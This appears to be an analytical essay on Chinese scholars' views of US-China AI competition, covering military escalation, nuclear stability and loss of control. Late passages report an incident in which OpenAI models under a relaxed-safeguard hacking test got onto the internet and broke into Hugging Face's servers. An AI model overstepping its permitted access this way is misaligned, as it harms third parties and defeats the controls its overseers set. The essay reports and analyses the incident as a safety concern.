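Lu Chuanying argues that China and the United States are following different paths in AI, which may mean that they are not in a race at all. American officials usually say that they are. A Brookings podcast in June 2026 played clips of Interior Secretary Doug Burgum saying that the United States could not lose the "AI arms race" to China and President Trump saying that the country was leading "by a lot". Xiao Qian of Tsinghua rejects that description. Other Chinese scholars accept that there is a contest but have their own views of what winning would mean.

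### Xiao Qian's objections

Shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the AI Race*, called the idea of a race appealing but "deeply misleading". Xiao's first argument is that the idea hides how much the two countries' AI industries depend on each other. Supply chains, researchers and open-source projects cross borders, and even the most advanced systems build on earlier work from many countries. This is a good reason to doubt that every Chinese gain is an American loss. But rivals can depend on each other and still race. Samsung, for example, makes screens for the iPhone and also sells phones that compete with it. American export controls work only because Chinese companies need foreign chips and machines, so the connections Xiao describes are part of what the two governments are fighting over.

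Xiao also thinks that people who believe they are in a race put speed ahead of safety. They share less information and start to see proposals to manage risks together as concessions. Each country then repeats the other's work and may overlook dangers that the other has already found. This objection concerns the effects of the word "race", so it would stand even if the word were accurate. It leaves out commercial competition, however. American companies compete with one another, as Chinese ones do, and would hurry to release their models even if the two governments were friends.

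Xiao seems most worried that thinking in terms of a race breeds mistrust. Officials who assume that one side's gain is the other's loss will interpret even defensive steps as hostile. Suppose a Chinese cloud company stockpiles chips because it expects a new American ban. An American official who believes the two countries are in a race could see the stockpile as an attempt to get ahead and tighten restrictions, which would give the company a reason to buy even more.

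Two days later, Xiao (2026) conceded in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that no major power wants to fall behind, a concession also made in the CISS collection that followed. This weakens the case against calling the competition a race, because if neither country wants to fall behind, each has to speed up when the other does, and they will behave much like racers whatever they call it. Still, a country that only wants to keep up can slow down when its rival does, while one that wants the largest possible lead would see the rival's pause as an opportunity.

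In the first essay, Xiao writes that a new description "does not require abandoning competition" and proposes managing risks separately from the contest over capabilities. Xiao seems to want to protect safety talks from the contest, which is more realistic than denying that the contest exists.

By August, Xiao was assessing China's standing in AI. The Beijing start-up Moonshot AI had recently released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. In Tsinghua CISS's *Beyond the AI race* (2026), an essay for *China Daily*, Xiao called the question of who is winning "increasingly incomplete", but also described China as a "rising global AI leader" and listed its strengths. Xiao then contrasted a vision of AI as a strategic asset that governments guard with export controls and alliances with a vision of AI as a global public good. Xiao credited China with the second,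 citing its offer of 5,000 training places for developing countries.

Xiao wants to judge AI partly by whether it narrows the gap between rich and poor countries, not only by how models rank on benchmarks, the standard tests of their abilities. That may well be the better measure, but it also suits China, which ranks second on the benchmarks, just as the benchmarks suit the United States.

Some Americans share Xiao's dislike of the word "race". On the Brookings podcast, Kyle Chan, the think tank's technology specialist, said that the idea of a race "flattens everything". David Edelman, the former official who takes part in the CISS–Brookings dialogue, thought Americans often used it to justify policies after the fact, but he also said that the race was "more baked into the dynamic in China". He gave little evidence for this, but there is some in Chinese texts. The State Council wanted a "first-mover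 advantage" in 2017, and Di Dongsheng of Renmin University titled the last part of a 2025 essay "How to Win the Sino-American AI Competition".

### Encircling the cities

Di thinks the two countries want different things from AI. Di compares Americans to Daoists seeking immortality. They expect a general-purpose model to suddenly match or surpass the best experts in every field and then improve itself faster and faster, so they fear China will get there first. The Chinese, who in Di's view have never really believed in gods, treat AI as an experienced craftsman who keeps getting better at particular trades. They use it in mines, ports and hospitals, and their companies look for paying customers from the start.

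Di's main evidence is a visit to one profitable robotics company, and Di admits that DeepSeek and some others are also pursuing general-purpose AI. Chan draws a milder version of the same contrast, calling China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". He means that Chinese leaders are convinced AI will transform the economy but are not preoccupied with AGI.

The essay's best-known image comes from the Chinese civil war. In the late 1920s the Communists were too weak to hold large cities, so Mao Zedong built up bases and recruits in the countryside, and his armies took most of the big cities only at the end. In Di's analogy, the cities stand for the American companies that lead in closed, general-purpose models, and the countryside stands for the rest of the world's developers and governments. Chinese companies win these users over by giving their models away, which keeps the American companies from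 gaining a monopoly. Di introduces the idea with "If I understand correctly" and, at that point in the essay, presents it as the effect of what Chinese companies are already doing, not as a plan drawn up in Beijing.

Di advises China to capture foreign markets even at a loss, arguing that data and cash flow may eventually decide the contest. More than six billion people live outside China and the United States, and Di expects the country whose AI collects their data and earns money from them to improve faster. Cheap products would attract users, whose data and payments would help to make better products. Di wants China to export self-driving vehicles, household robots, surgical systems and even military systems this way, and compares the result to how Chinese factories lowered the prices of manufactured goods.

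When a foreign company downloads an open model and runs it on its own computers, the Chinese developer normally gets neither its data nor its money. The free models that Di recommends could therefore spread Chinese technology without funding its next generation. Cars and robots are more promising, because a manufacturer earns money on each one and may be able to collect data from it.

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, gives another reason for doubt in an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk. Chinese and American labs first train their models on largely the same internet data, most of it Western. Recent progress has come increasingly from later training on specialised data, and China's industry for producing that data is still young. Records of millions of people chatting with a cheap model might not help much.

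The analogy with Mao also assumes that territory stays captured. A hospital that uses a Chinese chatbot this year can switch to an American one next year, though replacing a surgical robot would be harder.

Di is gloomy about where the competition leads. Di expects speculation in AI to reach hysteria and then collapse between 2026 and 2030, as internet shares did in the crash that began in 2000. Di thinks the collapse could come when investors realise that AI keeps getting closer to superintelligence without reaching it, and advises them to move into gold, silver and Chinese currency. Di also predicts that university degrees will lose their value and that having a job will become a privilege. Di doubts that abundance will bring harmony, and expects governments to give the most to the groups they fear most. Di calls this "distribution according to disruption", a pun on the socialist slogan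 "distribution according to labour".

These forecasts are hard to reconcile. An AI that could do the work of most professions, and build and repair its own robots, would be close to what many people mean by AGI. Yet Di suggests that the American dream of superintelligence is mostly a comfort to companies losing ground to Chinese rivals. Perhaps Di doubts only that a godlike machine will appear. But if AI can replace most workers, reaching that point first could matter a great deal, and the case for prioritizing adoption becomes weaker. Doubts about AGI have also become harder to defend since Di's essay appeared in September 2025. In June 2026, Edelman said on the podcast that some form of AGI had arguably arrived already.

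### Spreading AI, or simply not losing

Cai Cuihong of Fudan also considers adoption important, but as only one part of the contest. In the August 2026 interview with Guancha.cn, Cai described a change from competition "governed by scarcity" to competition "governed by diffusion". When AI ability is scarce, the main question is who has the best model and the chips to train it. When ability spreads easily, it also matters how quickly it reaches factories and other countries, how widely people use it, and how many developers build on it. Cai thinks both contests are now under way.

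Cai thinks the abilities of models spread easily, but chips, computing power, data, platforms and military uses are still scarce. An American company can lose its lead in models when a Chinese company releases an equally good one for free, but a lead in making chips can last for years because a rival has to build factories and learn to run them. Cai therefore doubts that either country can win permanently, and thinks a lasting ability to innovate matters more than a short-term lead in models.

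Cai and Di propose very different ways to win foreign users. Di recommends subsidies and diplomatic pressure, while Cai says China should give other countries more choice and not replace their dependence on America with dependence on China. There is also a practical reason for Cai's approach, since foreign customers worry about data security and intellectual property, and Cai expects geopolitical rivalry to make them more suspicious. A health ministry that bought a Chinese diagnostic system under pressure from Chinese diplomats, for example, would probably worry more about where its patients' records went.

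Cai is also less impressed than Di by how China uses AI at home. China has many applications, but Cai says that in industry, health care and finance, Chinese developers still need to turn systems that merely work into reliable ones.

In September 2025, Huang Ping, who studies innovation at the Chinese University of Hong Kong's Shenzhen campus, wrote in *China's AI Path and the Needham Question* that America wants to win but that "not losing" would be as good as a win for China. The Needham question, named after the British historian of science Joseph Needham, asks why modern science arose in the West and not in China. Huang favours the answer that Chinese scholars traditionally valued useful knowledge more than knowledge for its own sake. On this view, China is weak at going "from 0 to 1", or making original breakthroughs, and strong at going "from 1 to 10", or improving and selling what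 already exists.

Huang concludes that China should avoid spending too much on basic research and should use government demand to create markets for AI. This would be risky if Americans stopped sharing their discoveries, but Huang argues that nobody can seal off basic science and that Washington blocks only technologies. That argument works less well for frontier models than for published science, since the leading American companies now keep many of their training methods secret.

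### The report that Peking University withdrew

A government needs to know where it stands before it can choose between keeping up and pulling ahead. Wang Jisi's institute at Peking University published an assessment of where China stood in early 2022, but soon took it down.

The institute posted *China-US Strategic Competition in Technology: Analysis and Prospects* on Sunday 30 January. *A Beijing think tank offered a frank review of China’s technological weaknesses* (Normile, 2022) is the best account because *Science*, which published it, had downloaded a copy of the report. According to its own description, the eight-page text was an abridged interim version of a longer study. Wang oversaw the work, and a doctoral student and two research assistants contributed. Asia Times counted five other researchers and students but also put Wang in charge.

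Wang's team compared the two countries in information technology, AI and aerospace. They concluded that China trailed the United States in most fields, matched it in a few and led in very few. In AI, they thought the United States had better chips and algorithms, while China was strong in computer vision and face and speech recognition.

Wang's team worried most about talent. According to South China Morning Post's *Tech war*, they wrote that 34 percent of China's top AI talent had stayed to work there, while 56 percent had gone to the United States. Of the Chinese who had studied AI in America, 88 percent had remained. Wang's team gave no source for these figures, but a later study that Qian cites found similarly that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025.

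The team's most awkward finding was that decoupling would hurt both countries, but "China's losses may be greater at present." They explained that American sanctions were already disrupting the daily work of Chinese companies and laboratories, while the American information technology industry showed no obvious damage. They also expected Washington to form an alliance of democracies that would make it harder for China to import key components and attract skilled people. They wrote this before the chip controls of October 2022, and with "at present" they allowed that the balance could change.

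By Friday 4 February, the link to the report on the Chinese messaging service WeChat led to a notice that the author had deleted it, according to South China Morning Post's *US-China tech war*. The institute gave no reason. Asia Times dates the removal to Thursday, after news organisations in Hong Kong, Taiwan and the United States had covered the findings. The China Project's *Why did a Peking University paper on China’s tech deficiencies get deleted?* said the report was online for less than a day, which doesn't fit these dates.

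Denis Simon, a specialist on Chinese science policy at Duke University, told Normile that the reasons were probably political. The China Project guessed that officials disliked the question of whether China could find its own technological path without America as a guide. The foreign headlines may have mattered as much as the findings, especially in the week the Winter Olympics opened in Beijing. Judging by the notice, the institute deleted the report itself, though it may have been ordered to.

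A year later, Wang (2023) covered the same three fields in English in *The Coming Technology Picture*. The study reads like a reworking of the withdrawn report and reaches almost the same conclusion, that China is behind in most areas, level in a few and ahead in an "extremely small number". Wang still wrote that decoupling had a tremendous impact on China's information technology industry, but left out the claim that China would lose more than America.

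This suggests that scholars could admit China was behind, at least in English, but had to be more careful about saying that American pressure would hurt China more. An American official who wanted tighter controls would have found that sentence very useful. But Wang may have changed his mind, or written differently for foreign readers.

### Who is ahead now?

More recent authors are generally more confident than Wang's team, but they still see American strengths.

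| Author and date | Where the United States leads | Where China leads or is level |
|---|---|---|
| Di, September 2025 | Slightly ahead in AI overall; the very best researchers | Number of skilled developers; energy; a "stalemate" over chips |
| Huang, September 2025 | General-purpose models and chip design | Specialised uses in industry; scale and low cost |
| Cai, in Guancha.cn, August 2026 | The strongest closed models; chip design; private investment | Open-source models; a complete industrial system |
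| Xiao, for Tsinghua CISS, August 2026 | Not stated | Turning research into products; links between universities, companies and investors |

Di is the most optimistic about chips. Di takes China's rejection of the weaker chips Nvidia designed for it as a sign of stalemate and expects a "strategic counterattack" within five years. The terms again resemble those of Mao, who divided the war against Japan into an enemy offensive, a stalemate and a counter-offensive. But refusing foreign chips doesn't show that China has enough good ones of its own. Nine months later, Chan said American controls were still limiting Chinese labs' computing power and slowing their progress.

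Di's confidence in Chinese algorithms has even less support. Di bases it partly on a claim of inborn ethnic talent for mathematics, and the only evidence cited is photographs of mathematics Olympiad winners and AI teams. China's large population and intensive training would be a simpler explanation.

Cai is more careful. Guancha.cn's editors wrote in their introduction that Chinese models still trail the most advanced American ones. Cai answered that Kimi K3 showed the gap narrowing, but that Moonshot admitted in its technical report that the model was behind the strongest closed American ones. Cai also cited a Stanford estimate that private AI investment in 2025 was about 23 times as high in the United States as in China, but warned that the estimate leaves out Chinese state funds.

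Independent tests support Cai's wording. In July 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world. By mid-September it had slipped to ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to *As the world debates the risks of AI* in The New Indian Express. In the same article, Samm Sacks, now at Johns Hopkins University, called the gap between American and Chinese models "narrow and fragile".

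Qian, writing in the autumn of 2026, found that Chinese models had stayed months behind American ones over the past year. Qian's measures included the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. In June, Edelman said that the lead was three, six or 18 months, depending on whom one asked. There is no agreed number, but "some months" fairly describes the gap in late 2026. These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, so they leave out any that labs in either country keep private.

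The gap looks larger or smaller depending on how it is measured. Shen Yujing and Dong Jimeng took their figure of 2.7 percent to mean that the two countries were now running side by side. That percentage compares scores, while a lag in months compares the dates when each country's models reached a given level. Both measures can be accurate, because if the best score on a test rises by 5 percent a year, a model six months behind will score only about 2.5 percent lower.

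### What each definition means for policy

Whether six months is a large lead depends on what the contest is about. If the first AGI can rapidly improve itself, as Di says many Americans expect, a six-month lead could keep growing until nobody can catch up, and second place would be worth very little. In a contest over adoption, a country can be six months behind and still win customers with a cheaper product. Edelman said some companies had told him privately that they were uncomfortable with Chinese open models but would use them anyway. The models cost about 5 percent as much as American ones, and the companies' work didn't require AGI.

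A government that thinks adoption decides the outcome would probably fund computing for factories, or loans to foreign buyers, before the largest possible training run. Chinese policy leans this way. RAND's *China's Evolving Industrial Policy for AI* (2025) found that discussion of AI is less abstract in Beijing than in Washington and focuses on economic and industrial uses. But it also found that Beijing supports every part of the industry, from chips to applications, to reach its 2030 goal.

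China has good reasons to keep working on frontier models even if adoption matters most. Kimi K3 attracted foreign attention because it was close to the best models, and few developers would build on a free model that was three years out of date. An official who saw only a one-in-ten chance that the first AGI would decide the whole competition might still spend heavily on AGI research to avoid being far behind. Cai says that "valuing application does not mean abandoning frontier innovation". He sees the two countries converging, as Americans work on power grids and factory uses while the Chinese strengthen their frontier models, basic research and chips.

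Huang's goal is for China not to lose. Huang would let the United States lead in many areas but wants China to keep pace with each new generation of technology, so China would have to speed up whenever American companies did. Huang writes that direction matters more than speed, but then describes the race as "counted in days" and wants local governments to have more freedom to experiment.

These definitions could change. The chip shortage that encourages China to spread AI widely also gives its scholars a reason to prefer a contest that depends less on chips. Huang openly bases the goal on China's strengths and weaknesses. If Chinese factories could make enough advanced chips, or a Chinese lab released the world's best model, some of these scholars might take more interest in reaching AGI first.

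## How dangerous do they think an AI arms race would be?

Chinese scholars who warn about an AI arms race may mean any of three dangers. The two armed forces may push each other to deploy AI faster than their commanders can manage it. One government may mistake a technical accident for an attack. Or developers may lose control of an advanced AI system. These dangers overlap, but they need different remedies. Even perfectly reliable software would not stop two militaries from competing, and two governments on good terms could still lose control of a badly designed model.

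### From the battlefield to the nuclear forces

Qi Haotian of Peking University gives the most detailed account of the military danger, in the June 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues. Qi thinks the two countries could "win the race but lose security", with better weapons but a greater chance of a war that neither wanted. Qi's reasons are that each side's deployments push the other to spend more, and that the two countries have little trust in each other and few ways to communicate. Qi traces the effects of AI through three levels of military activity.

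At the tactical level, AI improves individual weapons and units. Drones need less help from their operators, analysts process intelligence faster, and units can fire sooner after spotting a target. Qi calls this one of the most direct and intense areas of competition, but thinks the effects are still fairly limited. If a drone mistakes a fishing boat for a patrol vessel, people may die, but commanders will often have time to find out what happened before anyone else fires.

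At the level of a whole theatre of war, AI combines reports from many ships, aircraft and satellites and advises commanders on what to do. Speed matters much more here. If both sides have systems that recommend a response within seconds, an officer who stops to check the advice may lose the initiative, so officers on each side have a reason to accept it unchecked. Qi fears that such a battlefield could move too fast for human commanders or "seduce" them, and that an isolated incident could quickly grow into a confrontation that is hard to contain.

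AI could weaken nuclear deterrence, partly by influencing what leaders believe. Qi does not think the main difficulty is AI controlling the launch of nuclear weapons. AI may already have sorted the satellite images, ranked the warnings and drafted the summary that a president reads, so even a president who keeps to the 2024 agreement on human control of nuclear weapons can base a decision on a forged video or a biased assessment.

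Qi bases the description of the tactical level on systems that both armed forces already use. In the rest, Qi reasons about what such systems might do in a crisis, but cites no case in which military AI has caused an escalation. There may be no such case, since two nuclear powers have never fought each other with these command systems.

### Why hidden missiles matter

Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear power has reason to strike first, because its target could still retaliate. Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States* distinguishes two Chinese approaches. Many international relations scholars and diplomats think nuclear problems can't be separated from the wider relationship between countries. Some technical experts and military scholars prefer a narrower approach, considering only whether countries have much incentive to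 launch a nuclear attack or to build more arms. Qi's nuclear argument is easiest to follow in this narrower sense.

Suppose the weaker of two countries has 100 nuclear missiles on trucks, which it moves around and hides. If the stronger country could find and destroy 80 of them in a surprise attack, the remaining 20 would be enough to destroy several cities, and no sane government would attack. Now suppose that AI gets better at searching satellite images and tracking vehicles, and the stronger country can find 95. That improvement from 80 to 95 percent would cut the force left for retaliation by three quarters, to five missiles. A missile-defence system that could never stop 20 missiles might stop five.

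The stronger country may now be tempted to strike in a crisis. The weaker one, doubting that it could retaliate, faces what Qi calls a "use it or lose it" dilemma, in which it must fire its missiles early or risk never firing them. Its leaders might also put the missiles on higher alert or let local commanders launch them, which would make an accidental launch more likely. All this could happen even if neither government wanted a war, as long as each feared that the other was about to start one.

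Qi says the weaker side could face this dilemma "in theory" but doesn't say which country that is. Most readers will assume it is China, which has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States. Ding and Jiang (2025), in *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability*, are more direct, accusing Washington of extending military AI from conventional to nuclear weapons to keep its superiority. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, reports that Chinese analysts see AI in American nuclear command systems as a threat to China's ability to retaliate, and expect China to respond by making its missiles more mobile and better at getting through defences. Jamestown cites a March 2025 publication from the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, which published Ding and Jiang's article in one of its journals that month, so this is probably the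 same argument.

Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan, the second of those authors, also worries about defences in space. In a May policy brief, Jiang (2026) writes that Starlink satellites could carry interceptors, lasers or jamming equipment, and that President Trump's Golden Dome missile-defence project makes the problem worse. In the example above, such defences would threaten the five missiles that survived.

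The logic is sound, but it assumes that AI could help an attacker locate nearly every missile at the same moment. The attacker could never be sure how many it had missed. The weaker country could also use AI to choose better hiding places or place decoys, or it could build more missiles. If an attack destroyed 95% of its missiles, it would have ten left out of 200, compared with five out of 100.

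These responses make a successful first strike less likely, but they also amount to an arms race. A government needs only to suspect that its missiles are visible to order more. Qi's reasoning therefore gives more reason to expect a build-up than a nuclear war.

Qi recommends that the two countries promise each other not to use nuclear weapons first. China already says it won't, so Washington would be making the larger concession. Such a promise might calm a crisis if both sides believed it, but it wouldn't make nuclear missiles harder to find.

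### Worse than a security dilemma

Qi thinks both countries want to tilt the military balance in their own favour, which would make the competition harder to stop than a simple security dilemma. Two countries that wanted only safety could end their arms race if they found a way to prove it, perhaps by letting inspectors confirm that a new radar can't guide missiles. But if countries want an advantage, being honest about their aims may make the race worse. If Beijing learned for certain that Washington wanted the ability to find China's missiles, it would have a stronger reason to arm than when it only suspected this.

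Qi therefore writes that "rational recognition of common risks is not by itself sufficient" to stop the cycle. Qi is more pessimistic than the other contributors to the collection, most of whom hope that shared dangers will bring the two governments together. But Qi has some hope that the competition can be managed, and points out that Washington and Moscow set up hotlines and signed agreements while each still wanted to be ahead.

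Qi offers little evidence that both countries want to change the balance. Qi describes the United States as aiming to preserve its advantages on future battlefields, which sounds more like defending the current balance than changing it. If China alone wanted change, the competition could be just as dangerous, but responsibility for it would be less evenly shared than Qi suggests.

Even research meant for defence can intensify the competition. A government that wants to protect its power grid, for example, can train an AI model to find flaws in the grid's software before hackers do. The same model could find flaws in another country's grid, and that country can't tell from outside which use the model's owner intends. CISS's podcast *Between Rivalry and Risks* (2026), recorded in May around Trump's visit to Beijing, spent about a minute and a half on "How to overcome the security dilemma of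 defensive R&D". Xiao Qian of Tsinghua hosted Sun Chenghao, Jiang and Gu Dengchen, an expert on industrial policy.

China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, seems to have reacted in this way four months later. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. Chen cited the models' abilities and did not allege that anyone had used them against China.

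### When a malfunction looks like an attack

Xiao is more worried about accidents than about deliberate use of military AI. In the same spring 2026 essay that criticises talk of a race, Xiao writes that an AI system can fail because of a technical error, biased data, a hallucination (a false output that looks plausible), or an unexpected interaction with another system. Officials could then mistake a malfunction for a coordinated attack, or an unintended output for a strategic signal. Xiao adds that AI acts fast, so governments have less time to find out whether the act was deliberate.

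This argument depends largely on distrust between the United States and China. If an American AI system disrupted Canadian air traffic, Canadian officials would probably assume a fault and call Washington, but Chinese officials might not do the same if it happened in China. Xiao therefore proposes that the United States and China hold exercises, jointly or in parallel, in which their experts work through a system failure that one side could misread.

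Jiang describes a related problem in which the attack is real but hard to identify. Someone can jam a satellite for ten minutes, leaving no damage and little evidence. Jiang thinks a country might use these methods for "probing attacks" during a crisis, and that this would raise the risk of miscalculation. Chinese and American experts have discussed the problem for years. In 2021 the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies and the Carnegie Endowment published a joint report on cyber threats to the systems that control nuclear weapons. A spy who breaks into such a system to read messages may look just like a saboteur trying to disable it.

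Dong Ting of CISS applies similar reasoning to forged videos, fearing that leaders will react before anyone knows what is true. Where trust is low, officials assume the worst about anything they can't yet explain, and a forgery can cause a diplomatic protest within hours, long before experts finish examining it. Dong compares this with the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when leaders learned too slowly what the other side meant. One message from Khrushchev took nearly 12 hours to reach Kennedy in readable form.

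A Soviet false alarm in September 1983 gives Xiao's fear some support. An early-warning system reported American missiles in flight after its satellites detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. The system was not AI, but its malfunction looked like an attack. Petrov's doubts helped prevent a disaster, and a faster system might have left him less time to question the warning.

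An incident in July 2026 came closer to what Xiao had described. Zhong Yan's (2026) commentary *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who should take the blame if AI gets out of control?"), published on the website of the party journal Qiushi, retells OpenAI's account. Researchers had relaxed the safety restrictions on two of the company's models to test their hacking ability, but had not given them direct access to the internet. During the test, the models found a security flaw, got online, worked out that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face might hold material from the test, and broke into its servers.

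Nobody at OpenAI had ordered an attack on Hugging Face, and by Zhong's account, OpenAI came forward a few days later. Both companies are American and could settle the matter between themselves. If the servers had belonged to a Chinese ministry, officials there would have found an American company's best models inside their network and might not have believed it was an accident. So there is now at least one real case of an AI system unintentionally doing something that looked like an attack, though there is still no known case of a government responding to one with force.

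Qi proposes that the two countries set up a channel for such moments, used only to check whether a dangerous anomaly is real, how far it has spread, and whether someone has faked it. They would quickly exchange a few facts, such as the time, the sector affected and how confident each side is about the cause, and leave blame for later. Zhang Hongjiang, a visiting professor of AI at Tsinghua, also thinks such a channel would reduce misjudgement, according to Zaobao's report on a September 2026 forum, *AI失控风险浮现 专家吁建立多层防线加强跨国合作*. But Zhang admitted that nobody yet knows how serious an accident must be before one country has to tell another.

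### What military authors write

Most of the scholars above are civilians, and several regularly meet Americans who share their worries. Officers and defence engineers publish in their own journals. CSET's 2024 study *China’s Military AI Roadblocks*, by Sam Bresnick, draws on 59 Chinese-language articles published between 2020 and 2022, many by officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict* reports Bresnick's finding that many Chinese defence experts feared AI could make conflicts escalate rapidly and uncontrollably, possibly to nuclear war. An earlier CSET review found that Chinese experts thought American AI was ahead, and that many worried about AI's effects on stability, whichever country developed it.

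RAND (2026) used a larger and newer sample of more than 100 articles, published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 journals affiliated with the PLA. RAND also examined statements by senior officers. It focused on how the PLA is adopting AI, and what stands in the way, as part of a goal of matching or surpassing the American military by mid-century.

These reviews are good evidence that the fear of escalation extends beyond scholars who talk to foreigners. We can't tell from them how common it is, because "many" could mean a third of the authors or nearly all of them. Bresnick was also looking for problems that Chinese experts see in military AI, which probably turned up more worried authors than a random sample would have. Even if every author agreed, that would be evidence only that they fear escalation, not that it is likely.

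These scholars fear an AI arms race, but that does not make them want less AI. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, lists Chinese experts' concerns about weaker deterrence, arms races, accidental escalation and nuclear misuse, and notes that China is pursuing capabilities similar to those of the US. Yuan (2026), in APLN's *China and AI-Military Integration*, finds that Chinese analysts see AI as a historic chance to "overtake on a curve", a motor-racing phrase for passing a rival on a bend. An officer can hold both views. If machines will soon make battlefield decisions in seconds, the officer has reason to fear such a war and a stronger reason not to fight it with the slower machine. Qi describes something close to this, and the journals are probably the best evidence for it.

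### Yan Xuetong's calmer forecast

Yan Xuetong of Tsinghua expects an intense arms race and thinks it will make war less likely. *China-U.S. relations in 2035 according to Yan Xuetong* (Jia, 2026) translates Yan's summary of one of the main arguments in his new book, which forecasts international politics to 2035. As the Chinese armed forces catch up in size and quality, Yan writes, both sides will want an advantage more strongly and spend more on intelligent weapons and on reorganising their militaries. But each will also be more afraid of the damage the other could do, so preventing war will become the main subject of their military talks.

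Yan also expects the two countries to behave more alike. In Yan's view, a much stronger country seeks a quick victory while a much weaker one prepares for a long struggle, so they easily misread each other. Equals tend to match each other's actions. Yan says Washington did not expect China to match its tariffs so firmly in 2025, but would expect it from an equal. Yan also cites the Cold War, when people feared a third world war more in the early years than after Washington and Moscow had reached a rough balance.

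Yan's view partly agrees with Qi's. In the hidden-missile example, the danger comes from inequality, since one side can find the other's missiles and may be tempted to destroy them. If China closes the gap, as Yan expects, that particular danger should shrink. Qi is describing the present and Yan a situation nine years away, so the rivalry could be dangerous now and become safer later.

Yan thinks peace depends on leaders who understand each other and fear the consequences of war, whereas Qi and Xiao worry that leaders could stumble into war because a machine was wrong or too fast. Even two governments with identical strategies could misread a false alarm. The Soviet false alarm of 1983 happened long after the superpowers had reached the balance that Yan considers stabilising.

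Equality can also be dangerous. If China and the United States could each find nearly all of the other's missiles, they would be equals, but whichever fired first might win. Deterrence depends on the ability to retaliate after an attack, and two equal countries may both lack it. Jiang (2026) objects more broadly in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that nuclear deterrence relies on manipulating risk and therefore always carries a danger of escalation.

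More history supports Yan's forecast than Qi's argument, but most of it comes from one rivalry, which ended without a nuclear war partly through luck. Yan's earlier predictions, which ran to 2023, were 82.3 percent accurate by Yan's own scoring. That is a good result if the scoring was strict, but Yan may have been lenient. In most of the forecasts for 2035, Yan writes that something "may" happen, which will make them hard to score.

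The disagreement is therefore more about accidents than about the arms race. Yan does worry about one kind of accident, in which artificial general intelligence acts against human will, with consequences "no less severe than nuclear winter". Yan expects the two countries to negotiate rules for AI and then promote them to the rest of the world, much as Washington and Moscow did with nuclear non-proliferation.

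### Losing control of the AI itself

Chinese authors use "loss of control" to mean two things. When Qi applies it to a battlefield, it mainly means that commanders can no longer stop a conflict from escalating. Yan and Xue Lan use it to mean that the AI system itself no longer does what people want. These are separate problems, since a war could escalate even if every AI system worked as intended, and an AI system that people can't control could cause a disaster in peacetime.

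Xue Lan, who heads an institute on international AI governance at Tsinghua, discussed the second meaning in a July 2026 interview with People's Daily, the party's main newspaper (translated by Pekingnology, 2026). Xue divides the risks of AI into misuse, loss of control, and wider effects on society, and calls loss of control "the most concerning". Xue thinks both misuse and loss of control have begun to appear. The worst case Xue describes is an AI that keeps improving itself without human engineers, because nobody could then know how capable it might become. Xue says this stage "must be avoided" and that humanity must keep ultimate control.

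Sun Chenghao also counts loss of control over advanced systems and the difficulty of understanding how large models reach their answers among the risks that no country can handle alone. Sun hopes these risks will lead China and the United States to see themselves as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors. At the September forum, Zhang, the AI specialist at Tsinghua, called the Hugging Face incident "quite shocking" because the models had gone beyond the limits people set for them. Zhang emphasised that the models meant no harm and were only trying to finish a task.

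That incident is the best evidence these authors have. It shows that a capable model may break through a barrier that blocks its goal. But it happened during a test in which researchers had deliberately relaxed the safeguards, and the models were looking for test material, not power. The claim that a machine could become impossible to stop is still an argument about future systems, and Chinese commentators often rely on foreign specialists to make it. Zhong cites Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI escapes control completely, as well as the doubts of Yann LeCun, who thinks people project their own behaviour onto machines.

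None of these scholars says that China should stop developing advanced AI because of the danger. Xue said that more people in the industry are asking whether to pause. When the interviewer asked whether a pause could work, Xue talked about the risk of self-improvement instead. Xue also said that people in China are more hopeful about AI than Europeans and Americans because Western societies remember the painful early stages of industrialisation, while the machines that reached China were already mature. The interviewer suggested that China's collective memory is more of having fallen behind, and Xue agreed that a fear of falling behind exists. Someone who shares that fear may consider slowing down as dangerous as going too fast.

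### The official and party texts

Two non-scholarly texts from the autumn of 2026 give an idea of how the state and the party discuss the same dangers. The state text is an article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published on 13 September in the magazine of China's internet regulator. The party text is an essay published on 16 November in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal.

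Chen begins with competition. In the translation by Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Chen calls AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" and quotes Xi Jinping's instruction to keep the initiative in developing and governing it. Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* summarises the six risks that Chen then lists:

- **Political security.** Hostile forces could use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up opposition.
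- **Cyberattacks.** AI makes hacking cheaper and easier, which endangers China's critical infrastructure.
- **Spying and leaks.** Some Chinese users put sensitive information into foreign AI products.
- **Monopoly.** Countries that lead in AI restrict others in the name of national security.
- **Social governance.** AI could severely disrupt the way officials manage society.
- **Warfare.** AI is fundamentally changing how armies fight.

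None of the six risks is loss of control over AI. Chen discusses the last risk very differently from Qi. Chen writes that whoever uses algorithms to perceive, judge and strike more precisely will hold the initiative on the battlefield, and gives the American and Israeli conflict with Iran as an example of AI moving from a supporting role to a key one. Chen treats the war as evidence that such AI is effective, and uses it to argue that China must not fall behind in military AI. Zaobao's summary, at least, does not mention machines drawing two armies into a war by mistake.

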